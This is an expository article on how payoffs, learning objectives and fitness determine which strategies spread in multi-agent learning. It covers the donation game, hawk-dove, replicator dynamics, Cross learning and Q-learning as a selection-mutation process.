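# How Learning Objectives and Reward Structures Determine Which Strategies Are Selected in Multi-Agent Learning

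## Payoffs, strategies and the two ways a strategy can spread

Multi-agent learning is the study of agents that adjust their behaviour from experience while the agents around them do the same. The agents may be animals, people or computer programs, and biologists, economists and computer scientists have each built their own models of them. Each agent's task can change, because behaviour that earns well today may earn badly once the others have responded to it. Researchers disagree about what decides which behaviours become common and which disappear. The candidates are the rewards on offer, the quantity each learner tries to increase, how it changes its behaviour, and the pattern in which the agents meet.

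### Games and equilibria

A mathematical game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. In the donation game, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives the other agent a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the cooperator, while defecting changes neither agent's payoff. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) used b = 2 and c = 1 in their simulations for *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. The table below shows the resulting payoffs, with the row agent's payoff first in each pair.

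| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the donation game, an agent raises its payoff by 1 if it defects instead of cooperating, whatever the other agent does. But if both defect, each gets 0, while each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known kind of social dilemma, in which each agent has a reason to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it.

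A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the donation game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a version in which joint stag hunters earn 4 each, a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 1. This game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

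Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, has no equilibrium in fixed actions, since at least one player could always do better by switching. Its equilibrium requires mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. Game theorists value these strategies by their average payoff. If both players choose each action one third of the time, every action averages 0 and neither player gains by changing strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if agents can use mixed strategies.

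### Spreading by copying

The definition of an equilibrium leaves open how players reach one. Biologists came to that question by studying why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but hold off when a rival turns its unprotected side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether such restraint could benefit the individual animal, and not just its species. They simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five fighting strategies, with 60 points for winning and −100 for a serious injury, and used the points to measure what a contest adds to an animal's reproductive success. A population of "Hawks", which always fight dangerously, was easy to invade because a Hawk averaged −19.5 against another Hawk, while a "Mouse", which flees at the first dangerous blow, averaged 19.5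 against a Hawk.

From this they drew the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy: one that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff of strategy I against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J, one of two things holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so the mutant does worse against the incumbents than they do against each other; or
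- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so the mutant ties against the incumbents but loses out once mutants start meeting mutants.

The second condition is needed because a mutant that merely ties can become common by chance. It is strict enough that the article's leading example, "Retaliator", narrowly fails it. Retaliator fights dangerously only in reply to a dangerous attack. Mouse never attacks dangerously, so all four pairings of the two strategies average 29.0, and Mouse can drift into the population without a lower payoff. When everyone uses an evolutionarily stable strategy, the population is in a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable.

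The later textbook version, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), keeps only two strategies. Animals contest a resource worth V. Two hawks fight, and each is as likely to take the resource as to suffer an injury costing C, so each averages (V − C)/2. A hawk takes everything from a dove, and two doves share. With V = 2 and C = 4 the payoffs to the row animal are:

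| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Let h be the share of hawks. A hawk averages −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h, and a dove averages 1 − h. These are equal when h = V/C = 1/2. Hawks earn more than doves below that share and less above it. To check whether the half-and-half mixture is stable, suppose a mutant plays hawk with probability m. Every strategy earns 0.5 against the mixture, so the first condition gives a tie. The second condition compares what the mixture and the mutant each earn against the mutant. The mixture earns 2(m − 1/2)² more, which is positive for every m except 1/2, so it is stable. However, its average payoff of 0.5 is lower than the 1 that a population of only doves would earn.

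One hawk facing one dove is also a Nash equilibrium of this game, but animals drawn from a single population cannot coordinate on it without a cue for which role to take.

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, added the motion that the stability test leaves out. Suppose the individuals using strategy i multiply at a rate fᵢ. The whole population then grows at the average rate f̄, each strategy's rate counting in proportion to its share xᵢ. Differentiating the share gives the replicator equation:

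dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Taylor and Jonker called fᵢ the fitness of the strategy and set it equal to the payoff the strategy earns against the current population. In their model, a strategy can spread because successful individuals leave more offspring who behave as they do, or because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. Either way, a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average, however low that average is. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero because the equation only changes the shares of strategies already present.

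The example games behave quite differently under it.

- In the donation game cooperators earn exactly 1 less than defectors at every mix, so the share x of cooperators changes at the rate −x(1 − x) and shrinks towards nothing.
- In hawk-dove the share of hawks changes at the rate h(1 − h)(1 − 2h), which carries any mixed population to one half.
- In the stag hunt, stag hunters earn 1 + 3x when their share is x and hare hunters always earn 3. Stag takes over from any start above two thirds and hare from any start below.
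- Rock-paper-scissors never settles. Garrido-Merchán simulated the equation from shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and found the population circling the equal mixture, with the product of the three shares constant apart from rounding. After 50,000 small steps the share of rock was 0.419, close to where it began.

The static test for evolutionary stability mostly agrees with how a population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker proved that, under a mild technical condition, a population near an evolutionarily stable mixture returns to it. The converse, that a mixture the population returns to is evolutionarily stable, holds with two strategies but can fail with three. In one of their three-strategy examples, the population returns to its mixture after a small disturbance, even though a group of mutants using two of the strategies in fixed proportion would out-earn the residents on average. The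 two kinds of mutant earn different amounts, so selection changes their proportion before the group can take over. When generations come in separate steps, the population can overshoot and may not return to an evolutionarily stable mixture. The same problem could affect learners, which also move in steps.

### Spreading by learning

A strategy can also become common without anyone reproducing or copying. In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has raised its reward. Computer scientists call the agent's strategy a policy. A common way to store one is as a list of adjustable scores, one per action, which a function called the softmax turns into probabilities. If θ(a) is the score of action a, the agent chooses a with probability

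p(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(k)),

where the sum runs over all actions k. Equal scores give equal probabilities, and raising one score makes its action likelier at the expense of the rest.

A policy gradient method changes the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Write J(θ) for the expected reward and ∇J(θ) for the list of its slopes, one for each score. Each update is then

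θ ← θ + η ∇J(θ),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take an agent in the one-round donation game whose scores for cooperating and defecting are both 0, so that it cooperates half the time. Its expected payoff falls by 1 for each unit of cooperation it adds, which makes the slopes −0.25 for the cooperation score and +0.25 for the defection score. With a learning rate of 1, a single update takes its chance of cooperating from 50% to about 38%. In practice the agent has to estimate those slopes from the rewards it happens to receive, so real updates are noisy.

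In the copying model of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), an individual occasionally picks a new strategy at random. Otherwise, it compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and may adopt the role model's strategy. The probability of adoption is one half when their payoffs are equal and rises as the role model's payoff increases relative to its own. New strategies enter the population only through the random picks. A gradient learner, by contrast, can reach a strategy that no one around it has ever used, but it can only take small steps in directions that increase its payoff.

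Still, the two processes are easy to describe in the same terms. An opponent faces the same odds of hawk play whether half the animals in a population are hawks or a single animal plays hawk half the time, and Taylor and Jonker's mathematics applies equally to both cases. With very small steps, certain learning rules even follow the replicator equation itself.

### Repeated games and strategies with memory

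Defection wins the donation game when two agents meet once. If they meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what has happened, and an agent that cooperates can gain more than it gives up. The number of possible strategies is then enormous, so researchers usually limit how much an agent remembers. The limit is convenient, but it also reflects a human limitation. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, point out that people recall past dealings poorly, especially over long periods.

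A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round: both agents cooperated, only the agent itself did, only the other did, or neither did. Some models add a fifth probability for the opening round. A reactive strategy ignores the agent's own last move, so it needs only two probabilities, p for cooperating after the other cooperated and q for cooperating after the other defected. Three reactive strategies recur in the literature. Always defect has p = 0 and q = 0. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, so it copies the other's last move. Generous tit-for-tat keeps p = 1 but sets q somewhat above zero, so it sometimes cooperates after the other defects.

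Forgiveness matters because agents make mistakes. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, keep every probability slightly away from 0 and 1 so that long-run payoffs do not depend on the first round. This restriction can also be read as a small rate of error in carrying out a strategy. The table gives each strategy's long-run payoff against a copy of itself, calculated with their formula for b = 2, c = 1 and probabilities kept between 0.01 and 0.99.

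| Strategy | p | q | Long-run cooperation | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 0.99 | 0.33 | 97% | 0.97 |

When one of two tit-for-tat players makes a mistake, it sets off a chain of retaliation that only another mistake can break. Over the long run, the players lose half the available gains. If they instead forgive defections one time in three, they recover nearly all of those gains.

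Whether an agent gains by cooperating with a given reactive partner depends on the difference between the partner's two cooperation probabilities, r = p − q. Wolfe and Plotkin reason that each extra time the agent cooperates, it loses c and its partner cooperates r extra times on average, each worth b to the agent. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff when r exceeds c/b, which is one half here. Tit-for-tat has r close to 1, so it strongly rewards cooperation. Always defect has r = 0, so it gives no reason to cooperate. A partner with p near 1 and q above one half is too forgiving, because r is then below one half and the agent gains by exploiting it.

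The same arithmetic produces a great many equilibria. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, worked out every case in which a reactive strategy is a best reply to itself, for a class of games that includes the donation game. With b = 2, c = 1 and no errors, their conditions leave three families:

- p = 1 with q at most one half, which sustains full cooperation (tit-for-tat belongs here if it opens by cooperating);
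- q = 0 with p at most one half, which sustains defection;
- p − q equal to one half, against which every strategy earns the same.

Each family contains infinitely many strategies. We therefore learn very little from a report that two learners "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated game, since they may be earning 1 a round or nothing.

### Payoff, learning objective and fitness

Which equilibrium is selected depends on three quantities that many models treat as one. The payoff is what the game gives an agent. The learning objective is what the agent's updates increase. Fitness determines how often others copy an agent's strategy or its learning method. Modellers can choose to equate two of these quantities. Maynard Smith and Price equated payoff with fitness when they measured contests in reproductive success, and models of selfish learners equate payoff with the learning objective.

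McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and their co-authors distinguish an agent's learning objective from its payoff. In their model, an agent considers a slightly altered strategy and keeps it only if its objective increases. A selfish learner's objective is its own payoff. The alternative learner's objective is sometimes the two agents' total payoff and sometimes the equality of their payoffs. On a slower timescale, agents can switch learning rules based on the payoffs those rules have brought.

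A one-round donation game is enough to show the difference. An agent cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y. The agent's payoff is 2y − x, which falls as x rises, so a selfish learner ends up defecting. The pair's total payoff is x + y, which rises with x, so a learner that maximizes the total ends up cooperating. The two kinds of learner are then mixed in equal numbers and paired at random, and others copy them in one of two ways.

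| Learner's objective | Learns to | Average payoff | Fitness if copying follows own payoff | Fitness if copying follows the pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The pair's total | Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

When copying follows an individual's own payoff, the three quantities coincide for the selfish learner, and selfish learning spreads. If an engineer instead runs many pairs and copies both members of the pairs with the highest total payoffs, the cooperative learner spreads, although it earns less than the selfish one. The game and both objectives are the same in the two cases.

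### Four views of what decides the outcome

Some researchers treat learning as a form of natural selection, in which an agent's possible actions gain or lose probability in the way that strategies gain or lose shares of a population. On this view, the outcome depends on which actions earn more than the current average and on where the agents start. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, by Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, surveys the models based on this view. Other researchers hold that optimisation is a different process, whose outcome depends on the objective and the exact update rule. On their view, agents that copy and agents that follow a gradient can learn different strategies from the same payoffs.

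The other two views differ on what a designer should change to get a different result. One is to change the reward, because learners given another objective learn another strategy, as in the example above. The other is to keep every learner selfish but change how the agents meet and how fast each of them learns. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, found that brief encounters across a population can reverse the direction selfish learning takes in stable pairs. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, selfish learners with a common learning rate ended up always defecting, while learners whose rates varied widely enough ended up playing generous tit-for-tat.

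## The view that learning is a form of selection

The view that learning is a form of selection treats a single learner's policy as a population, with the actions as its competing types. Bloembergen and colleagues match the terms like this:

| Learning | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Agent | Population |
| Action | Type |
| Policy | Distribution over types |
| Reward | Fitness |

In an agent's population of actions, an action "multiplies" when the agent becomes more likely to choose it and "dies out" when its probability falls to zero, though nothing literally reproduces. When two learners play each other, each has its own population, and the fitness of an action in one depends on the mix of actions in the other.

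Several learning rules from psychology, economics and computer science follow the replicator equation. This is a better argument that learning is a form of selection than matching up the terms of the two, which proves little because one could relabel almost any process that changes probabilities.

### From Cross learning to the replicator equation

Cross learning, which dates from 1973, is about as simple as a learning rule can be. The agent holds a probability xᵢ for each action i. It picks an action, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and updates its probabilities with a learning rate α:

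- for the action it chose, xᵢ ← xᵢ + αr(1 − xᵢ);
- for every other action, xⱼ ← xⱼ − αr xⱼ.

The chosen action's probability rises by a fraction αr of the gap between it and 1. The other actions' probabilities shrink by the same fraction, so the total remains 1. Any positive reward makes the chosen action more likely, even when another action would have earned a larger reward. The agent does not compare rewards or calculate their average.

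The average appears only in the expected change. Let uᵢ be the expected reward of action i, given what the other agents currently do. Two things can happen to xᵢ in a round:

- with probability xᵢ the agent chooses i, and xᵢ rises by αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average;
- with probability xⱼ it chooses some other action j, and xᵢ falls by αuⱼxᵢ on average.

Weighting each change by its probability gives

E[Δxᵢ] = αxᵢuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − αxᵢ Σ xⱼuⱼ,

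where the sum runs over the actions other than i. Multiplying out the first term leaves a piece −αxᵢ · xᵢuᵢ, which is exactly what the sum lacks to cover all the actions. The completed sum is the agent's average reward ū, so

E[Δxᵢ] = αxᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

If each round counts as α units of time, then as α shrinks towards zero the dynamics become dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū), which is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness. The factor xᵢ appears in biology because every individual of a type can reproduce, but in Cross learning because the agent reinforces an action only when it chooses it.

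This calculation gives the average change, while an actual learner follows a random path. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that this path approaches the solution of the equation as the steps shrink. They called the result a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory".

The donation game provides a simple check. Its payoffs run from −1 to 2, so adding 1 and dividing by 3 brings them into the required range. Suppose both agents cooperate half the time. Cooperating then earns 1/3 on average and defecting earns 2/3. When an agent cooperates, its probability of cooperating rises by α/6 on average, and when it defects, that probability falls by α/3. Each action occurs half the time, so the expected change is −α/12. The replicator equation gives the same figure, 0.5 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −1/12 per unit of time.

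Bloembergen and colleagues also checked the result by simulating pairs of Cross learners with α = 0.001 in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. From several starting policies in each game, the learners' paths matched the curves predicted by the replicator equation.

The equation also predicts how fast types spread, which is not obvious from the learning rule. Rare types spread slowly because there are few of them to multiply. In the rescaled donation game with α = 0.001, an agent that starts by cooperating 99% of the time takes about 13,800 rounds to fall to 50%, and one that starts at 99.9% takes about 20,700. Defection earns a higher reward from the first round in both cases, but the agent seldom tries it and so seldom reinforces it.

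### Small steps, bounded payoffs and a finite horizon

In Garrido-Merchán's theorem, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the match holds over any fixed finite stretch of time as the step size goes to zero.

The bounds on payoffs keep the probabilities valid, since a large negative reward could push the chosen action's probability below zero. A game can be rescaled to fit these bounds with little harm, because adding a constant to every payoff leaves uᵢ − ū unchanged and dividing by a constant only slows the motion. But adding a larger constant makes each update bigger and the learner noisier. Börgers and Sarin also examined cases where their conditions for an exact match fail. In those cases, the replicator equation still describes part of the motion, but there is also a second effect called probability matching. The term comes from psychology, where it means choosing actions in proportion to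 how often they succeed, instead of settling on the best one.

Small steps matter because they let random changes average out. Over 1/α rounds, the systematic changes add up to order 1, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave a deviation of order √α, which is a few percentage points when α = 0.001.

The theorem applies only over a finite horizon. It fixes a length of time T first and then shrinks α, so it covers about T/α rounds. It does not cover what happens if α stays the same and the agents keep playing. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* that a Cross learner's policy stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1. A run of luck can move a learner towards such a point against the direction of the replicator equation.

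In the donation game, when both agents cooperate, each receives a rescaled reward of 2/3, and both become more likely to cooperate again. If they keep cooperating, the chance that either defects shrinks geometrically, fast enough that the run of cooperation may never end. With α = 1 and both agents starting with a 50% chance of cooperating, the chance that they cooperate in every round is about 15%. With α = 0.1, it is about two in a hundred million. This chance is above zero for every fixed α, although under the replicator equation every mixed starting point leads to defection.

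Ianni (2012) concludes in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement* that the long-run behavior of such a process may differ dramatically from its finite-time approximation. Cross learners may even come close to a strict Nash equilibrium, where each player would do strictly worse by changing its action, and then fail to settle on it.

Ianni's remedy is a learner whose steps shrink with experience, following a model by Roth and Erev. The model works like an urn that holds balls of a different colour for each action. The player draws a ball at random, takes the matching action, and adds as many balls of that colour as the payoff it received. A payoff of 2 makes up 17% of the urn's new contents if the urn held 10 balls, but only 0.2% if it held 1,000. For games with strictly positive payoffs, Ianni proved that players who come near a strict equilibrium after a long period of learning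 will stay close to the replicator path indefinitely, with a probability that approaches one as that period grows. This guarantee is local, so it does not establish which equilibrium the players will come near, or whether they will come near one at all.

A further limit concerns what the equation can stand for when there are many learners. Bloembergen and colleagues' table turns one learner into a population, but a population of learners is something else. Take a large group of Cross learners who meet at random in the donation game, and suppose that they cooperate 50% of the time on average. The group could consist of

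- learners who each cooperate half the time;
- equal numbers who cooperate 10% and 90% of the time; or
- equal numbers who always cooperate and who always defect.

The replicator equation for the group as a whole treats these groups alike. But each learner's probability of cooperating, x, changes in proportion to x(1 − x), so cooperation falls only 36% as fast in the second group as in the first, and not at all in the third. Hu and colleagues therefore derived an equation for the whole distribution of policies. It assumes an infinite population, but it described simulations with 1,000 agents well. In this model, selection takes place within each learner, and nothing passes from one learner to another.

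### Multiplicative weights as a selection step

Cross learning matches the replicator equation only when its steps are tiny. Another rule, multiplicative weights, has the form of a selection step at any size. The agent keeps a positive weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round it multiplies every weight by a factor that increases with the action's payoff. In the exponential version, with learning rate η, the new probability of action i is

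xᵢ′ = xᵢ exp(ηuᵢ) / Σ xₖ exp(ηuₖ).

The denominator is the average factor, so an action's probability is multiplied by its own factor divided by the average. Biologists calculate a type's share in the next generation the same way. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes this calculation as qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of type i and wᵢ is its relative fitness.

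The following example shows one update with η = 0.1 for an agent in the hawk-dove game when the agent and its opponent each play hawk with probability 0.2.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Expected payoff | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Factor, exp(0.1 × payoff) | 1.150 | 1.083 |
| Factor relative to the average of 1.097 | 1.049 | 0.988 |
| Probability after | 0.210 | 0.790 |

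The probability of hawk rises by 0.0098. The replicator equation, applied for 0.1 units of time at its initial speed, gives 0.0096.

Unlike a Cross learner, a multiplicative-weights learner requires the payoff of every action in every round, including actions it did not take. Multiplying a weight by exp(ηuᵢ) is the same as adding ηuᵢ to a softmax score, so multiplicative weights is a softmax learner that adds up each action's payoffs. The softmax policy gradient also scales each change in score by the action's current probability, so it does not follow the replicator dynamics. Neural Replicator Dynamics removes that scaling.

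Several other rules have the same limit. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) collects reinforcement schemes that work differently but lead to the replicator equation, sometimes with an extra factor for each player. Bloembergen and colleagues report a similar result for a learner that lowers an action's weight according to how far its reward fell short of the best available. In the limit, this learner follows the replicator equation divided by a number that is the same for all its actions, which changes the learner's speed but not its direction. Speed still matters in a game, because if one player adapts faster than the other, their policies can follow a different joint path.

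Learning rules with the same continuous-time limit can still behave differently, because real learners take steps of finite size. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compared a biological model of selection, a model of imitation, and exponential multiplicative weights, all of which have the replicator equation as their continuous-time limit. At finite step sizes, the three can behave drastically differently, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions, and multiplicative weights may cycle instead of settling.

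### Q-learning adds a term that acts like mutation

Under the replicator equation, an action can become so rare that the agent effectively never tries it again. In biological populations, mutation counters this by reintroducing rare types. Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement learning methods, has a similar mechanism.

In a game without changing states, a Q-learner keeps an estimate Qᵢ of what each action pays. Suppose for now that it updates every estimate in every round, moving each a fraction α of the way towards the action's current payoff. With small steps this becomes

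dQᵢ/dt = α(uᵢ − Qᵢ).

The agent turns its estimates into probabilities with a softmax,

xᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Qₖ/τ).

The number τ is called the temperature. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost evenly among the actions, whatever its estimates, and at a low temperature it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

The equation for the probabilities follows in three steps. Differentiating the softmax shows that an action gains probability when its estimate rises faster than the average estimate:

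dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ/τ)(dQᵢ/dt − Σ xₖ dQₖ/dt).

Putting in the rule for the estimates gives

dxᵢ/dt = (αxᵢ/τ)[(uᵢ − ū) − (Qᵢ − Σ xₖQₖ)].

Finally, the softmax implies that Qᵢ equals τ log xᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every action. The constant cancels, which leaves

dxᵢ/dt = (αxᵢ/τ)(uᵢ − ū) − αxᵢ(log xᵢ − Σ xₖ log xₖ).

The first term is the replicator equation scaled by α/τ. The second does not depend on payoffs. It raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones, so on its own it would lead the agent to choose all actions with equal probability. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, therefore interpret the two terms as selection and mutation. Unlike mutation in nature, which can produce new types, the second term only redistributes probability among the actions already available to the agent.

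Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived an equation of the same form from a slightly different learner. Their agents add each reward to a memory that decays over time, and choose actions through a softmax of what remains. If the memory is perfect, the second (mutation) term vanishes and leaves the ordinary replicator equation, even though the agent still chooses at random. The mutation term therefore comes from forgetting, not from random choice alone. As old rewards fade, the differences between actions fade too, and the probabilities drift back towards equality unless new rewards restore the differences.

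Sato and Crutchfield also stress that their agents do not know they are playing a game. Each agent only receives rewards and updates its memory, yet together they follow the equations of evolutionary game theory. This may be the most attractive feature of the selection view. The agents learn without any model of their opponents, much as natural selection produces adapted behaviour without foresight.

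### Temperature and quantal response equilibrium

Taking α/τ outside the bracket makes the role of the temperature plain:

dxᵢ/dt = (α/τ) xᵢ [(uᵢ − ū) − τ(log xᵢ − Σ xₖ log xₖ)].

The temperature is the weight of mutation relative to selection. The motion stops when the bracket is zero for every action, and that requires uᵢ − τ log xᵢ to have the same value for all of them. Solving for the probabilities gives

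xᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uₖ/τ).

At a rest point, each agent plays a softmax of the true expected payoffs, which depend on what the other agents play. Game theorists call a combination of policies with this property a quantal response equilibrium. It resembles a Nash equilibrium between players who make mistakes, but are less likely to make the mistakes that lower their expected payoff more.

In the donation game defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so the equilibrium chance of cooperating is 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)).

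| Temperature | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% |

As the temperature falls, the rest point approaches the Nash equilibrium of mutual defection, which Garrido-Merchán gives as the general pattern. At high temperatures, the quantal response equilibrium becomes unique, and learners approach it from any starting point. *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi--Agent Learning* (2009) also finds that the rest points of Q-learners are not in general Nash equilibria when agents choose from a continuous range of actions.

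Two Q-learners at a temperature of 1 would each earn about 0.27 a round, while at the Nash equilibrium they would earn nothing. They do better because each keeps cooperating by mistake, which benefits the other. An observer who saw them cooperate a quarter of the time could easily think they had learned a cooperative strategy, although each learner's estimates correctly rank defection first.

Changing the temperature can also change which rest points are stable, and the number of rest points can change abruptly at certain temperatures, as Leonardos and Piliouras showed in work cited by *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026). The 2026 paper extends the analysis to games in which actions also change the state of the environment. Agents in these games have to weigh immediate rewards against later ones, and the derivation handles this by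 treating one part of the learning as much faster than the rest.

### Why ordinary Q-learning only roughly fits

The derivation assumed that the agent updates all its estimates in every round, but an ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it took. The estimate for action i therefore changes at the average rate αxᵢ(uᵢ − Qᵢ). Because of the extra factor xᵢ, the estimate for an action taken one time in ten moves a tenth as fast as it would if every estimate were updated in every round. Estimates for rare actions are therefore the last to reflect a change in the opponent's behaviour.

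The extra factor does not move the rest points, because Qᵢ stops changing at Qᵢ = uᵢ with or without it, but it does change the path that learning takes. This may matter little in a game with one rest point. In a game with several, however, two learners who start from the same policy could end up at different ones.

In 2010, Kaisers and Tuyls proposed a correction called frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which divides the learning rate by the probability of the action taken, so that rarely chosen actions get proportionally larger updates. On average, the larger updates offset the actions' lower frequency, and the learner follows the selection-mutation equation. But an action with a probability below the base learning rate α would get a step larger than 1 and overshoot its target, so α has to stay well below the smallest probability. Bloembergen and colleagues cite two independent proofs that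 frequency-adjusted learners converge near Nash equilibria in two-player, two-action games, provided the temperature gradually falls.

The equation did not quite describe the algorithm people were using, so researchers changed the algorithm to fit the equation. This makes the theory useful for designing learners, but the exact results hold for a family of rules chosen partly because they satisfy those results.

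### Is all learning selection?

Some authors make a much broader claim, which covers the training of neural networks as well as simple learners in small games.

Frank starts from the Price equation, a bookkeeping identity from evolutionary biology. The average value θ̄ of some trait can change for two reasons. Individuals with different trait values may leave different numbers of descendants, and the descendants may differ from their parents. If w is relative fitness, the identity reads

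Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ).

The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against it. Frank generalises this to many traits, adds a term for chance, and arrives at

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is the slope of performance. The metric M rescales the movement, and in natural selection it is the variation in the population. The bias b includes changes that do not come from the force, such as momentum that some optimisers carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. As a population narrows around its average, the slope becomes an ordinary gradient, and the formula describes an algorithm that updates a single set of parameters. Frank fits Newton's method, stochastic gradient descent, Bayesian updating and many other procedures into this form.

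The donation game shows what these procedures share under Frank's formula and how they differ. If cooperation has the trait value 1 and defection has 0, the average trait is the share of cooperators x, the variance of the trait is x(1 − x), and the slope of payoff is −1. Selection therefore changes x at the rate −x(1 − x), as the replicator equation requires. An agent that treats x as its parameter and follows the gradient directly has the same force, but its metric is 1, so x changes at the rate −1. When 99% cooperate, the second process is about a hundred times faster than the first. Both processes fit the formula, which gives no basis for preferring either.

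Frank acknowledges that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". It partitions whatever change occurs and defines fitness by the actual changes in frequency, so no experiment could contradict it, and it cannot predict which strategy two learners will reach.

Grimmer (2026) makes a related complaint in *Direct From Darwin*, calling the law "taxonomic rather than generative", and tries to improve on it by deriving optimisers from an explicit model of evolution. The model's individuals reproduce asexually. In each generation, selection multiplies each genotype's share of the population by its fitness, then blind mutation spreads offspring evenly in all directions around their parents. If the population is narrow enough, its average genotype moves up the gradient of log fitness, and the population's variance acts as the learning rate.

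Mutation would gradually widen the population and make the narrow-population approximation inaccurate. Grimmer therefore follows only a sample of the population in each generation, which makes the average drift at random. To simulate evolution faithfully, the variance of this drift must equal the variance added by mutation minus any growth in the variance within the sample. With noise of that size, stochastic gradient descent and several approximations to Newton's method exactly simulate the model's lineages, within the narrow-population approximation. Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, does so only with a modified momentum term.

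This result is more substantial than a shared notation, but it does not transfer easily to games. Grimmer assumes that a genotype's fitness does not depend on how common the other genotypes are, which allows lineages to evolve independently. That assumption fails in hawk-dove, where a hawk's payoff depends on the share of hawks. Treating each learner as its own population helps only until the opponent starts learning too. The opponent then responds to the learner's overall behaviour, which makes the lineages depend on each other again.

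*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) describes cumulative selection without populations or reproduction. It requires that a system's features vary at random, that some states persist longer than others, and that the persistence of each state resembles that of the states just before it. The paper's example is a single combination lock with 23 letter wheels, which has no offspring. Spinning all the wheels at random once per second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes.

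Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent meets the conditions for selection. The network's parameters vary because each update uses a random sample of the training data. They change quickly when far from an optimum, where gradients are large, and hardly move when near one. A small learning rate keeps each state similar to the last.

However, this process selects for persistence, and a persistent state need not have a high payoff. For the softmax agent in the one-round donation game described earlier, the slope of the payoff with respect to either score has size x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when the agent cooperates half the time and about 0.01 when it cooperates 99% of the time. Its near-certain cooperation will therefore last about 25 times longer than its even mixture, even though it earns less against any partner. Arthur's conditions do not distinguish a state that persists because it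 is good from one that persists because the learner has almost stopped changing.

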